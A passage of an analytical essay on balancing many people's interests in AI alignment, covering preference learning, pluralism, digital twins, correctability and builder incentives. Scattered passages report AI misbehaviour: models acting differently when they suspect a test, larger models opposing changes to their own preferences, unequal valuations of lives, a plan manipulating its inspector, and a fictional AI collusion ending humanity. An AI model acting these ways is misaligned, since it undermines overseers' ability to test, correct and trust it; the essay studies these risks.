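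If P, Q and R in the three-group example were answers to a prompt, each would have a Borda score of 0.5. Suppose group A then grew to 34% of the population, with B and C at 33% each. P's score would rise to 0.505, and RLHF without the penalty would train the chatbot to give P every time. If B were slightly larger instead, the chatbot would always give Q. With A at 34%, Nash learning would train it to give P 34% of the time, Q 32% and R 34%. Without the penalty, Nash learning amounts to Fishburn's maximal lotteries.

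Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per person. The equilibrium chatbot wins at least half its comparisons against any other, including the one with the highest average utility, U\*. Because the curve σ is steepest in the middle and flattens towards the ends, its win rate against that chatbot can exceed one half by at most β(U/4 − ℓU\*), where U is the equilibrium chatbot's average utility and ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β. Since the win rate is at least one half, this bound can't be negative, so U\*/U is at most 1/(4ℓ), the limit given above. The guarantee also holds with the penalty, if U\* is the best average achievable without moving further from the original chatbot.

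With β at 5, Nash learning therefore achieves at least 39% of the best possible average utility. But a minority can be badly served even when the average is high. Among X, Y and Z, Nash learning always gives X, which is the worst answer for 40% of people.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to groups by letting the chatbot answer different people differently. It could give X to the 60% and Y to the 40%, so everyone got their favourite. This is harder when groups overlap, because a person may belong to several groups but receives only one answer. Training separately for every combination of 20 groups could require more than a million training runs. The paper's algorithm avoids this, and the number of comparisons it needs grows slowly with the number of groups.

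They tested it with people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. On average, the best single choice or lottery for the worst-served group would have given that group 28% more utility than Nash learning did. With the new method, the gap was 8%. But the developers must name the groups beforehand, and the system must know who belongs to each. Minorities that nobody listed, or whose members prefer not to identify themselves, get no guarantee.

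### Three kinds of pluralism

Tailoring answers to groups is one form of pluralistic alignment, which tries to preserve disagreement instead of reducing it to one score. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) set out three versions. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In the example, 50% of people want a broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change.

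| Version | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Overton | Presents all three views |
| Steerable | Argues from a priority the user specifies, such as access for people with limited mobility |
| Distributional | Gives the three views in 50%, 30% and 20% of its answers |

The first takes its name from the Overton window, the range of views that a society considers reasonable. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 1,208 Americans how well eight models, none of them current, represented their opinions on 60 questions. The researchers grouped participants by how they voted on each other's statements, and counted a view as covered if its holders rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average. Each model covered between 35% and 41% of views. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight models covered it raises the figure to only 69%.

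This measure counts every view equally, however few people hold it. The researchers found six views on gun control. An answer covering two of them would score 33%, although those two could account for 66% of the participants. Weighting views by popularity would raise the score to 66%, but a model could then improve its score most easily by serving the largest groups.

People with opposing views may also approve of the same answer. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 divisive issues. Balanced answers, with a paragraph for each side, scored 0.68 out of 1 with people on the conservative side of an issue and 0.69 with those on the liberal side. Answers that argued only for a person's own side scored about 0.75, so balance lowered approval surprisingly little. The drop was larger on abortion, where conservatives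 rated the balanced answer 26 points lower than an answer on their side. One participant objected to a balanced answer about school vouchers, saying there weren't two sides to consider. As with the Habermas Machine's statements, people can approve of the same answer and still disagree about the issue.

The versions of pluralism can also interfere with each other. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that models covered fewer views once a user revealed their own belief, so a model that adapts to its user may leave out the disagreement that another version is supposed to show. Wu and Bodhwani add that a model told to answer as a member of some group may fall back on stereotypes.

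Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train several reward models and weight them to match the spread of opinion. For every pair of answers, the total weight of the reward models that score one answer higher should equal the share of people who prefer it. In the earlier example, a reward model with weight 0.6 that ranks X, Y, Z and another with weight 0.4 that ranks Y, Z, X would match people's preferences perfectly. In the paper's experiments, the weighted models together came closer to people's judgements than any single reward model could.

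The paper also proves that developers can drop reward models with extreme views and still match most comparisons fairly well. This could keep dangerous views out, but the method identifies extreme views only by how often they differ from other people's, so it might also exclude the unusual but harmless convictions of a small religious community.

A model can match the overall spread of answers without representing any group correctly. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one in which 80% of people choose option A and one in which 20% do. A model that reversed the two figures would be wrong about each group by 60 percentage points, yet would correctly predict that half the population chooses A. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) combines models of different communities, such as Democrats and Republicans, according to their share of the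 population. It acknowledges that the method assumes each model represents its community well, an assumption that is hard to test.

### From answers to shared decisions

All these methods learn from judgements about text. Somebody may prefer a clear argument for policy Q to a muddled one for policy P, even if P would give them a much better life. The comparisons also come only from people the developers ask, so they include nothing from animals, future people or the girl in Azerbaijan. The theorems about distortion cover only how much users value the answers they receive, not the effects on anyone else.

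Tailoring works for coffee because one person's cup doesn't affect another's. But groups A, B and C can't each have their favourite policy if all three depend on the same river. A chatbot that varies its answers can give each group its favourite about a third of the time, but the groups can't take turns with a permanent policy. If a model presents all three views, its readers still need some other way to decide.

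Chatbots need some rules that apply to all users. If one user can get instructions for making a dangerous virus, everyone else shares the risk, whatever answers they receive themselves. Dong and colleagues include such guardrails among the decisions a society must make about what to permit. They point out that counting how many people accept an option can't distinguish scattered, mild objections from a minority's strong, shared objection. Their minority veto therefore depends partly on which options each person finds acceptable. The comparisons used in RLHF don't show that, because someone who picks the better of two answers may find both unacceptable.

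## Could a system be built to such a specification?

Even if the parties agreed on whose interests count and how to combine them, engineers would still have to express that agreement in a form a machine could learn, have the machine predict what people would want, and train it to act accordingly. They would also need ways to check its conclusions and correct its mistakes. Today's AI systems are not superintelligent, but they provide some evidence about each step.

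### Expressing the target

Early writers on AI safety worried that nobody could write down everything people care about. In a classic example, recounted in *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), an AI told to make dinner finds the fridge empty and cooks the family cat. Language models have eased this worry, because they learn from ordinary text that people don't want to eat their pets. A developer could now write "divide the water fairly among the three groups", and a good model would understand roughly what that meant.

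A rough understanding of "fairly" isn't enough when the parties disagree. The word could mean the same amount for each person, the same for each farm, or more for whoever would otherwise lose a harvest. If the designers don't choose, the model will apply whichever meaning it learned in training. The designers therefore need an exact rule for aggregating the parties' interests, and applying that rule requires information about what each party wants.

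Behaviour alone can't supply that information. When Fred reaches for box A, a machine could conclude that he wants the diamond and has guessed wrong, or that he wants box A itself. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists a proved limit on deducing preferences and groups it with results in which different causes produce the same data, so collecting more of that data can't distinguish the causes. The machine has to assume something about the kinds of mistakes people make.

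Fred could say that he wants the diamond, and it would be reasonable to believe him. The assumption is harder to make when people dispute what counts as a mistake, as with the woman whose religious dress a secular observer attributes to social pressure.

### Predicting what people would want

Researchers have tested how well language models predict individuals by building "digital twins", models that answer questions as a particular person would. The most encouraging results come from Park and colleagues, who built twins of 1,052 people from interviews. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), twins built from both interviews and survey answers scored 0.86 on a general survey of American attitudes, where 1 means a twin predicts a person's answers as accurately as that person repeats them two weeks later. Twins built only from demographic facts scored 0.74. On economic games, the interview-based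 twins scored 0.66.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a harder test. They asked people and their digital twins the same new questions, drawn from 19 studies and covering 164 outcomes such as attitudes to hiring algorithms. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between the two answers, as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83.

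| What the model knew about each person | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Adding hundreds of personal answers to the demographic facts barely improved accuracy, though it helped somewhat in predicting who would answer higher or lower than others. The twins' average answers also differed from the human averages by about a third of a standard deviation, which is similar to the error from asking eight or ten real people.

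Newer models do better, but not by much. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, tested six models on how far Democrats and Republicans overestimate each other's hostility. The best correlation with individual answers was 0.22, from GPT-5.4. In one of 12 other experiments, the twins reproduced the average effect fairly well (0.94 against 0.76 for people), but their correlation with how individuals departed from the average was 0.003, so shuffling the twins' answers among the participants would have made almost no difference. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly warns that a low average error doesn't show that a model has captured anyone's personality.

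How much errors about individuals matter depends on the aggregation rule. A system that adds up utilities needs only the total, so these errors can cancel out. Nash's solution requires an estimate of each party's gain. The worst-off rule is especially sensitive, because the person who appears worst off may simply be the one whose situation the system has misjudged most. Real people's answers can correct a model's averages. GPT-5.4's estimates of partisan hostility differed from the human figures by about 26 points, but by under 4 after Wang and colleagues adjusted them using 500 people's answers. Most of the accuracy came from those answers, since the models' predictions reduced the variance of the estimates by at most 6.9%.

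These studies all test predictions of what people say now. CEV needs predictions of what they would want after learning and reflection, which nobody has observed. Peng and colleagues found that twins tend to be more rational than the people they represent, but the same twins also relied on stereotypes and showed ideological bias. An unusual answer could come from any of these, so it isn't reliable evidence of what the person would want after reflection.

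Researchers could at least test a model on smaller changes by having it predict, before a citizens' assembly meets, how members' opinions will shift. In the UK assembly, for example, support grew for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter. Accurate predictions would be evidence that models can predict the effects of discussion, though three weeks of discussion involves far less reflection than CEV assumes.

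### What models already prefer

A system that predicts people's wishes perfectly might still not act on them. Mazeika and colleagues tried to find out what goals models have already picked up in training. They had 23 models choose repeatedly between pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted a utility function to the choices:

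P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>)/√(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²)).

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² measures how much that utility varies between answers, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If x is one unit better on average and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses x 84% of the time. This kind of function fitted larger models' choices better. For the largest, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle.

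The researchers then varied N, the number of lives saved, in different countries and fitted a curve of the form U(N) = a ln N + b for each country. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If both curves had a = 1 and Japan's b were 2.3 higher, for example, saving ten Americans would have the same utility as saving one Japanese person, because ln 10 is about 2.3. GPT-4o also traded about ten Christians for one atheist, and valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. It might deny having such preferences if asked directly.

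If these numbers describe a real goal, training has produced an aggregation rule with very unequal weights that nobody chose. But the result depends on how the question is asked. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gave GPT-4o a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, and the model chose that option for every pair of countries. Without the middle option, a ranking of countries reappeared. The paper averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so the two studies don't measure exactly the same thing.

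Mazeika and colleagues had allowed for indifference in another way, by averaging each model's choices over both orders of the options. A model with no preference often picks whichever option comes first, and averaging turns this into an even split. They also found similar rankings across seven languages and several wordings of the question. Other tests have found much less stability. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models on two logically equivalent descriptions of a voting problem. The models chose one particular option 4.3% of the time under one description and 68.8% under the other.

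The forced choices still matter, because a system that allocates scarce medicine can't always answer "no preference". It could choose at random, but designers would need to know that it would actually do so.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, also question whether such preferences affect anything else a model does. They found coherent preferences in seven models, then asked the models to write essays, grant summaries, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked high or low. Judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to do well produced the better work 76.8% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the latest frontier models, and writing quality is only one kind of behaviour.

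This result makes the unequal values less alarming, but also less useful for controlling a model. If a model's stated preferences don't guide its work, changing them may not change its work.

### Training a system to pursue the target

Mazeika and colleagues tried to replace a model's preferences with those of a simulated citizens' assembly. For each question, a larger language model played six Americans, each with a profile from census data and a randomly assigned party, and voted as each of them. The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to choose each option as often as the assembly did. Its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political bias visibly fell.

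This is a promising sign that developers can move a model's stated preferences towards a collective target. But the six citizens voted without discussion, so the assembly was closer to a very small opinion poll. A group that makes up 2% of the population would have a member among six randomly chosen citizens only about 11% of the time. The target was one language model's prediction of how Americans would vote, with all the weaknesses of digital twins. And the new questions paired outcomes from the same list as the training questions, whereas a superintelligence would have to apply its target to situations unlike any in its training.

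The retrained model also didn't reliably act on its new preferences. Mazeika and colleagues asked it open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and checked whether it named the outcome it valued most. It did so 36.6% of the time before the retraining and 30.0% afterwards. The researchers take this as a sign that the model still uses its preferences about as much as before, but most of its answers didn't follow them.

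Training on cases that closely resemble a test can raise scores on that test without changing behaviour elsewhere. A system might divide water fairly in every training example and still neglect one group when it first had to divide something else. Developers could try to teach it the reasons for balancing interests as well as examples of correct divisions, but they would still need to test whether it applied those reasons in unfamiliar cases.

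### Checking an answer nobody knows

Developers usually test a system on questions whose answers they know. Nobody knows what eight billion people would want after reflection, but developers could check some properties of a system's decisions. For example, they could describe a dispute over water twice, swapping only the names of the two countries. If one country receives more water under its own name than under the other's, the system is favouring it. This test could catch unequal weights like GPT-4o's, but it would miss a system that treated everybody equally badly.

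A system that recognises a test might also behave well only during the test. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes said it thought it was being tested. This makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour in general, though it doesn't show that the model behaved worse elsewhere.

A mathematical proof could show that a system meets the specification, if anyone could supply one. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that results such as Rice's theorem rule out complete guarantees of security. The theorem shows that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property. But engineers need to check only the program they build, and they might design one that is unusually easy to check. Defining "balances people's interests" as a property that can be proved would be harder.

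The people who check the system's plan are also a risk. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build a CEV system and look at its plan before letting it act. They are horrified that the plan contains no glorious deaths in battle, so they override it. This imposes their own values on the future and prevents the moral progress that CEV was meant to allow. If they refuse on principle to look, they could miss a programming error that turns their world into paperclips. The plan might also contain something that manipulates whoever reads it.

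As a compromise, Yudkowsky suggests letting one person look and answer only "proceed" or "stop". After a "stop", the programmers would learn nothing else, so they couldn't use the inspector's reaction to steer the next attempt towards their own preferences. In Arbital's most extreme version, the inspector sits in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is "stop".

This check relies on an actual person, whereas the contributors' veto described earlier is itself an extrapolation. A fault in the extrapolation method could therefore corrupt both humanity's extrapolated wishes and the vote meant to catch the error. But a single inspector can still share the Greeks' prejudices, and may have to judge a plan too complicated for anyone to understand.

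Repeated attempts also weaken the check. Suppose nine in ten attempts contain a fatal flaw, and the inspector approves every sound plan but misses a fatal flaw one time in ten. With one attempt, the chance of disaster is 9%. With up to three, it is 22%, and if the programmers keep trying until the inspector approves something, it is 47%. Arbital warns that after a dozen tries, the plan that passed would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

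### Keeping the system correctable

If checks can miss serious errors, people need to be able to stop or change the system after it starts. A system uncertain about what people want might accept correction as new information, but one confident in its conclusions could treat correction as an obstacle to giving people what they really want. A CEV system might also rewrite itself, so it would have to remain willing to accept correction after doing so.

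Mazeika and colleagues asked models to rate futures in which one of their own preferences had reversed. Larger models were more opposed to reversals of their strong preferences. The researchers stress that this doesn't show models actively resisting changes. Zhou and Ackerman's results are another reason to be cautious about interpreting stated preferences. Brcic and Yampolskiy list the claim that people can't reliably interrupt an AI as unproven except under limited assumptions, so the matter is also unsettled in theory.

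Designers would also have to decide who may correct a balanced system. If one company can change the system's goals, the other parties depend on that company's goodwill. If everyone has to agree to a change, a faulty system could do great damage while they argue. Designers could let any of several parties pause the system but require broad agreement to change its goals, much as CEV requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. A party that was happy with existing conditions could then abuse the pause, so the rules would have to limit how long one party could keep the system paused.

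### Options our concepts don't fit

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer sets these technical difficulties aside and asks whether we could give a superintelligence sensible instructions even if it would follow them. It might have options no human has imagined. Nobody can give an example of such an option, so Conitzer imagines ants that have somehow aligned humans with their interests, and tells the story through seven fictional memoirs.

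| What the humans do for the ants | What happens |
|---|---|
| Perform tasks the ants understand | They build bridges and kill anteaters, but have no idea how to stop a disease |
| Seek the satisfaction of killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies |
| Study the world, but help only as before | They identify a deadly fungus and take no action against it |
| Provide information only | They can tell the ants where food is, but can't explain infection |
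| Take only actions the ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away, but may not use an antifungal |
| Protect ant hills without changing them | They expand into space to keep the ants safe, but no ant can leave Earth |
| Do what the ants would want if they understood | A council of humans debates the question, and engineers send some ants travelling at nearly the speed of light |

The last arrangement is closest to CEV. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because ants able to understand space travel would be very different from ants. The council might decide to maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but that would reflect the humans' ideas about what is good for ants more than what the ants wanted. If several colonies wanted different things, the council would also have to guess what compromise they would accept on matters none of them could understand.

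The analogy may exaggerate the gap. People can learn from explanations, and a superintelligence might explain its options well enough for us to choose. Conitzer considers this possible but sees no reason for confidence, and points out that physicists still lack a good intuitive understanding of quantum mechanics after a century. Some current alignment methods may suit AI that is only moderately ahead of us, or far ahead in only a few respects.

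The ants would surely want somebody to stop the fungus, even if they couldn't understand an antifungal. This suggests that people could reasonably ask for a system that protected them from disasters and otherwise took only actions they could understand. Such a system would miss many opportunities but leave people much more control over their future. Conitzer allows that we might settle for limits like these, as long as we acknowledge what we would give up.

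### Letting AI do the work

More capable AI might solve many of these problems. It could understand people's wishes better than a human designer could, notice contradictions in the instructions, and search for flaws in its own plans. Conitzer thinks that advanced AI below the superhuman level might help, especially if people avoided a race and took a long time to reflect. But Conitzer also thinks such AI would probably know as little as we do about how things look to a superintelligence.

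This hope is strongest where people can check the work more easily than they can do it. Suppose an AI system searched millions of policies and found the compromise described earlier, which all three groups preferred to an equal draw among P, Q and R. Each group could see that it would be better off, without trusting the AI's account of how it found the policy. But if the system predicted that B would prefer P after a thousand years of reflection, B would have no way to check.

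Using several AI systems to check each other would catch some mistakes. However, Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more alike as the models become more capable, probably because they learn from much of the same data. Systems that agree may therefore share the same error. A system capable enough to understand its target also may not pursue it, so designers would need some reason to trust their AI helpers before relying on them to align a more powerful system.

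### Whether one owner would be easier to serve

A system that serves one owner needs much less information than one that balances competing interests. It doesn't need an aggregation rule or a way to compare people's gains, and the owner can complain when it gets something wrong. In a balanced system, a complaint from one person might mean that the system made a mistake, or that it correctly decided that person should give way. On these points, LaCroix's argument that alignment becomes harder as more people have a stake in the result is convincing.

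The difference between serving one person and serving many is smaller at other steps. Training a system to pursue any complicated goal in unfamiliar situations is difficult, whether the goal comes from one person or from billions. A single owner can also be inconsistent, fail to understand the options, or approve a plan with hidden flaws. Serving many people has some technical advantages. Random errors about individuals can cancel out in a total, swapping the parties' names and checking whether the decision changes can reveal favouritism, and people with different interests have reasons to look for different mistakes.

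The extra difficulty also depends on how much the system decides. If it only prevented extinction and stopped the parties from attacking each other, it would need little more information about their wishes than a system with one owner would. If it chose how they should all live, it would need reliable predictions about billions of people and a defensible way to compare their gains, and current AI can't provide either.

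## Would those able to build it agree to?

Even if engineers could build a system that balanced many people's interests, the companies and governments with the means to build it would have to choose it over one that served only themselves. The argument that they would do so has four premises:

1. Builders would accept a smaller share of the future than they could get by winning alone.
2. They can bind themselves to that choice.
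3. Their rivals can check that they are keeping to it.
4. Nobody else gets there first with a system that serves fewer people.

### When a builder gains by joining

Suppose a builder values the future in proportion to the share it controls. It thinks it would win a race with probability p, and that the race would end in catastrophe with probability c. A joint project would give it a share s, with a risk of catastrophe d. If losing the race is as bad for the builder as a catastrophe, and both count as zero, it should join when

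s(1 − d) > p(1 − c).

If s is 0.5, d is 5% and c is 20%, the joint project is worth 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. A builder with an even chance of winning values the race at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, so it joins the project. If it thinks its chance is 70%, it values the race at 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and refuses to join.

The builder could ask for a larger share, but if two builders both think they have a 70% chance, each needs at least 59% of the future, so no division can satisfy both. With these risks, two builders can reach a deal only if their estimates of their own chances add up to less than about 119%. They can be slightly overconfident and still agree because the joint project is safer.

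A bet like the one on the colour of the cake could persuade both builders to join. Suppose they agree on a technical test that each is 70% sure of passing first, and the winner gets 80% of the future and the loser 20%. Each expects a share of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, which makes the joint project worth 0.589 to each, so both join. After the test, however, the loser's share is worth only 0.19, and it would do better to leave if it still thought it had more than a 24% chance of winning a race. Critch and Russell noted that such a bet helps only if the loser keeps its word.

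Diminishing returns make agreement much easier. In the earlier example of a millionfold expansion, half the stock gave a party with logarithmic utility 95% of the possible gain. Such a builder would value the joint project at about 0.90, more than the 0.80 it would assign to a race it was certain to win. Bostrom and colleagues think typical people have diminishing returns in power as well as wealth. Most would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling nobody's. But the people leading the race to superintelligence may not be typical, and someone with strong views about how the whole future should go may want to control all of it.

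Treating defeat as worthless also makes the joint project look better than it may be. If the builder expected a rival to treat it decently, and valued losing at 0.2, an even race would be worth 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.48, slightly more than the 0.475 from joining. Companies that promise to be generous if they win may therefore make a binding agreement less likely. A builder's confidence in its own caution may do the same. If it thought its own victory would carry only a 5% risk, it would value an even race at 0.475, the same as joining, even if it considered defeat worthless.

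### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Yudkowsky argues for early agreement on CEV because nobody can yet point to a particular result and insist on it. In an example on Arbital, Alice wants a future AI to follow her extrapolated wishes instead of Bob's. Carol has no reason to support Alice unless she expects Alice's wishes to be closer to her own than Bob's are. If Carol is choosing on that basis, she may as well ask for the AI to count everyone's wishes.

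Bostrom and colleagues argue that as long as nobody knows who will create superintelligence, most parties would gain from a scheme to share the wealth it produces, much as homeowners gain from fire insurance. The comparison is weaker for a leading AI company, which has a better idea of its chances of creating superintelligence than a country without an AI industry does.

A comment on Arbital's page had earlier objected that equal weights take influence away from the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the plan needs. In the model, a builder with linear preferences who received one share in eight billion would do better to race even if its chance of winning were one in a million. The contributors' veto would protect such a builder from a horrible result, but would not increase its share. But a builder who mainly wanted a long, comfortable life might get nearly everything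 it wanted from an equal share.

Designers could win over the first kind of builder by giving that builder's interests extra weight. The system would then be less impartial, and everyone else would have less reason to accept it. Early agreement is therefore most plausible if the people in charge care much more about living well than about deciding how others live.

Another reason not to wait is that one side in a negotiation might later have what Bostrom and colleagues call a "super-persuader", an AI able to talk almost anyone into almost any deal. The other side's signature would then be little evidence of real consent. They suggest that consent might count only if each party had its own qualified AI adviser.

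### What builders would be asked to share

Bostrom and colleagues propose criteria for superintelligence policy that they hope people with very different politics could support. The criteria below are the most directly relevant to an agreement between builders.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Universal benefit | Everyone exposed to the risk receives some of the gains |
| Epsilon-magnanimity | Values that are cheap to satisfy and face little opposition get at least a tiny share of resources |
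| Continuity | Order survives, and wealth and power don't become needlessly concentrated or change hands needlessly |
| Conditional stabilization | If a failure to cooperate would lead to catastrophe, somebody can step in to prevent it |
| Speed and decisiveness | Governments can act quickly, or can slow the technology enough to act in time |

The first two might cost a builder very little. If the world economy grew to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of it could pay everyone $40,000 a year. In the model, a winner who gave this away would keep the other 95%. Many builders would plausibly agree to that.

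But a guaranteed income is much less than a system that balances interests. The recipients would have no say in the rules they lived under, and couldn't stop the builder from changing its mind. Continuity requires more, because it is meant to keep power from becoming too concentrated. Continuity may also conflict with stabilization, which could require a singleton or intensive global surveillance.

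Proposals for joint international projects are intended to meet these demands through shared ownership. In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium, a single international body that would develop advanced AI while its member states banned such work everywhere else. Forethought has suggested learning from Intelsat, the satellite organisation founded in 1964, where countries' votes depended on their investment. Weighting votes by investment gives rich countries a reason to join, but the girl in Azerbaijan would have almost no influence over a system that could decide her future.

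### Checking that rivals keep the agreement

A builder could join a project and secretly continue its own. Suppose an undetected cheater is certain to win, with the same 20% risk of catastrophe as before. Successful cheating is then worth 0.80, while honesty is worth 0.475. If the others can shut out a caught cheater completely, inspectors need to catch cheaters about 41% of the time to remove the incentive to cheat. If the only penalty is a return to an even race, a caught cheater still gets 0.40, and inspectors need to catch cheaters about 81% of the time. Strong penalties can therefore make up for imperfect inspections, but countries and companies would have to be willing to impose them on a powerful rival.

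Inspectors could look for undeclared data centres, which need a great deal of electricity and equipment, but they would find it much harder to tell whether a declared system has the agreed goal. A country could respect every limit on computing power and still train the system to favour its own citizens slightly, and current tests might not reveal the bias.

In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, American and Chinese AI systems jointly design a successor called Consensus-1, which both governments expect to keep the peace. But neither designer is aligned with its own country. Consensus-1 is a real compromise between the two systems, which don't care about people, and humanity doesn't survive. The story is fiction and doesn't show that such an outcome is likely, but it does identify a weakness in letting AI systems negotiate and verify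 a treaty on our behalf, since each side has to trust its own system as well as the other side's.

### What the companies say they want to build

None of the leading companies has offered to build a single superintelligence that weighs everyone's interests. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a July 2025 letter, Zuckerberg says he plans to give everybody their own AI. He contrasts this with the aims of companies that want to direct superintelligence centrally, automate all valuable work and leave humanity living on "a dole of its output". Meta might agree to common safety rules, but joining one central project would mean giving up the plan that distinguishes it from those companies.

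In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) describes Microsoft's aim as AI that is subordinate to people, limited in its autonomy and mostly confined to particular fields, such as medicine or energy. He says it will always work "for all of us" but doesn't explain what it should do when people want opposite things. A system that only diagnoses diseases could leave most such conflicts to hospitals and governments, though somebody would still have to decide who received a scarce treatment.

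Suleyman admits that less safe forms of superintelligence might develop faster and operate more freely, and that overcoming this will take coordination between companies and governments. In the model, if joining slowed the builders enough to give an outsider, who had no chance before, a 20% chance of finishing first, the joint project would be worth 0.475 × 0.8 = 0.38. A builder with even odds in the original race would then go back to racing.

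Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public is further evidence of what builders will give up. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds one special share, which has no economic value but carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and could give away 98% and still have a say over that vote. Public shareholders will generally be unable to affect the result of any vote.

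The founders are thus prepared to part with most of their money but not with control. They have a reasonable defence, because investors might otherwise push the company to take more risks. A majority of seven people could also commit much of the company's voting power to a joint project without first persuading public investors. But outsiders would have little protection if the founders later changed their minds. A separate trust elects most of the board, though *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The founders' special share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of them in the jointly owned company, so any promise would also have to bind their successors.

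The filing also shows how competition limits what one company will do. Mowshowitz reads it as telling investors that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI, and that any slowdown must cover the whole industry. A month later, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, so the company will make some sacrifices alone. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

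### What governments have agreed so far

In September 2026, the heads of major AI companies asked the United Nations to regulate their technology. Amodei said that poorly managed AI could endanger all of humanity (AsiaOne, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). That week, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Their appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), mentions AI systems that had recently got around the safeguards in tests. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, welcomed the leaders' calls for coordination but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions (*Statement*, 2026).

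The Paris Call followed on 9 November. The official list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has nine governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Developers promised to build mechanisms for shutting down their models, even during training and internal use. They also promised to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

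The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that it sets no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

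These statements are evidence that many builders would accept rules that also bind their competitors. They are much weaker evidence that builders would reach the agreement a balanced superintelligence would need. The Paris signatories want to make AI safer and "widely available to all", but they did not agree on how to divide control of a superintelligence or whose wishes it should follow.

Safety rules can even make a joint project less attractive to builders, because they make racing less dangerous. If the rules cut a race's risk from 20% to 5%, a builder offered half the future would refuse whenever it thought it had a better than even chance of winning. At 20% risk, it would refuse only if it put its chance above 59%. The rules would still be well worth having, because everyone on Earth faces the danger while only a few companies are competing to win. But governments shouldn't assume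 that agreement on safety will lead to agreement on sharing power.

### The case for not building it

Even a joint project with a 5% risk of killing everyone would cause 400 million deaths on average in a world of eight billion people. Builders may compare that risk with the larger risk from a race, but most people would also want to compare it with having no superintelligence. Someone who thinks their life without superintelligence would be 97% as good as the life it could give them should reject the joint project, which offers only a 95% chance of that better life. Suleyman himself says he has met nobody with a reassuring answer to how to guarantee that superintelligence is safe.

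Someone who is dying might reasonably take the opposite view. Bostrom and colleagues point out that superintelligence could soon lead to much longer lives, so people who care about their own survival may want it quickly. Many of them could die before a long ban ended. The argument for waiting is that a society can still build the system later, but may not get another chance if it builds it badly.

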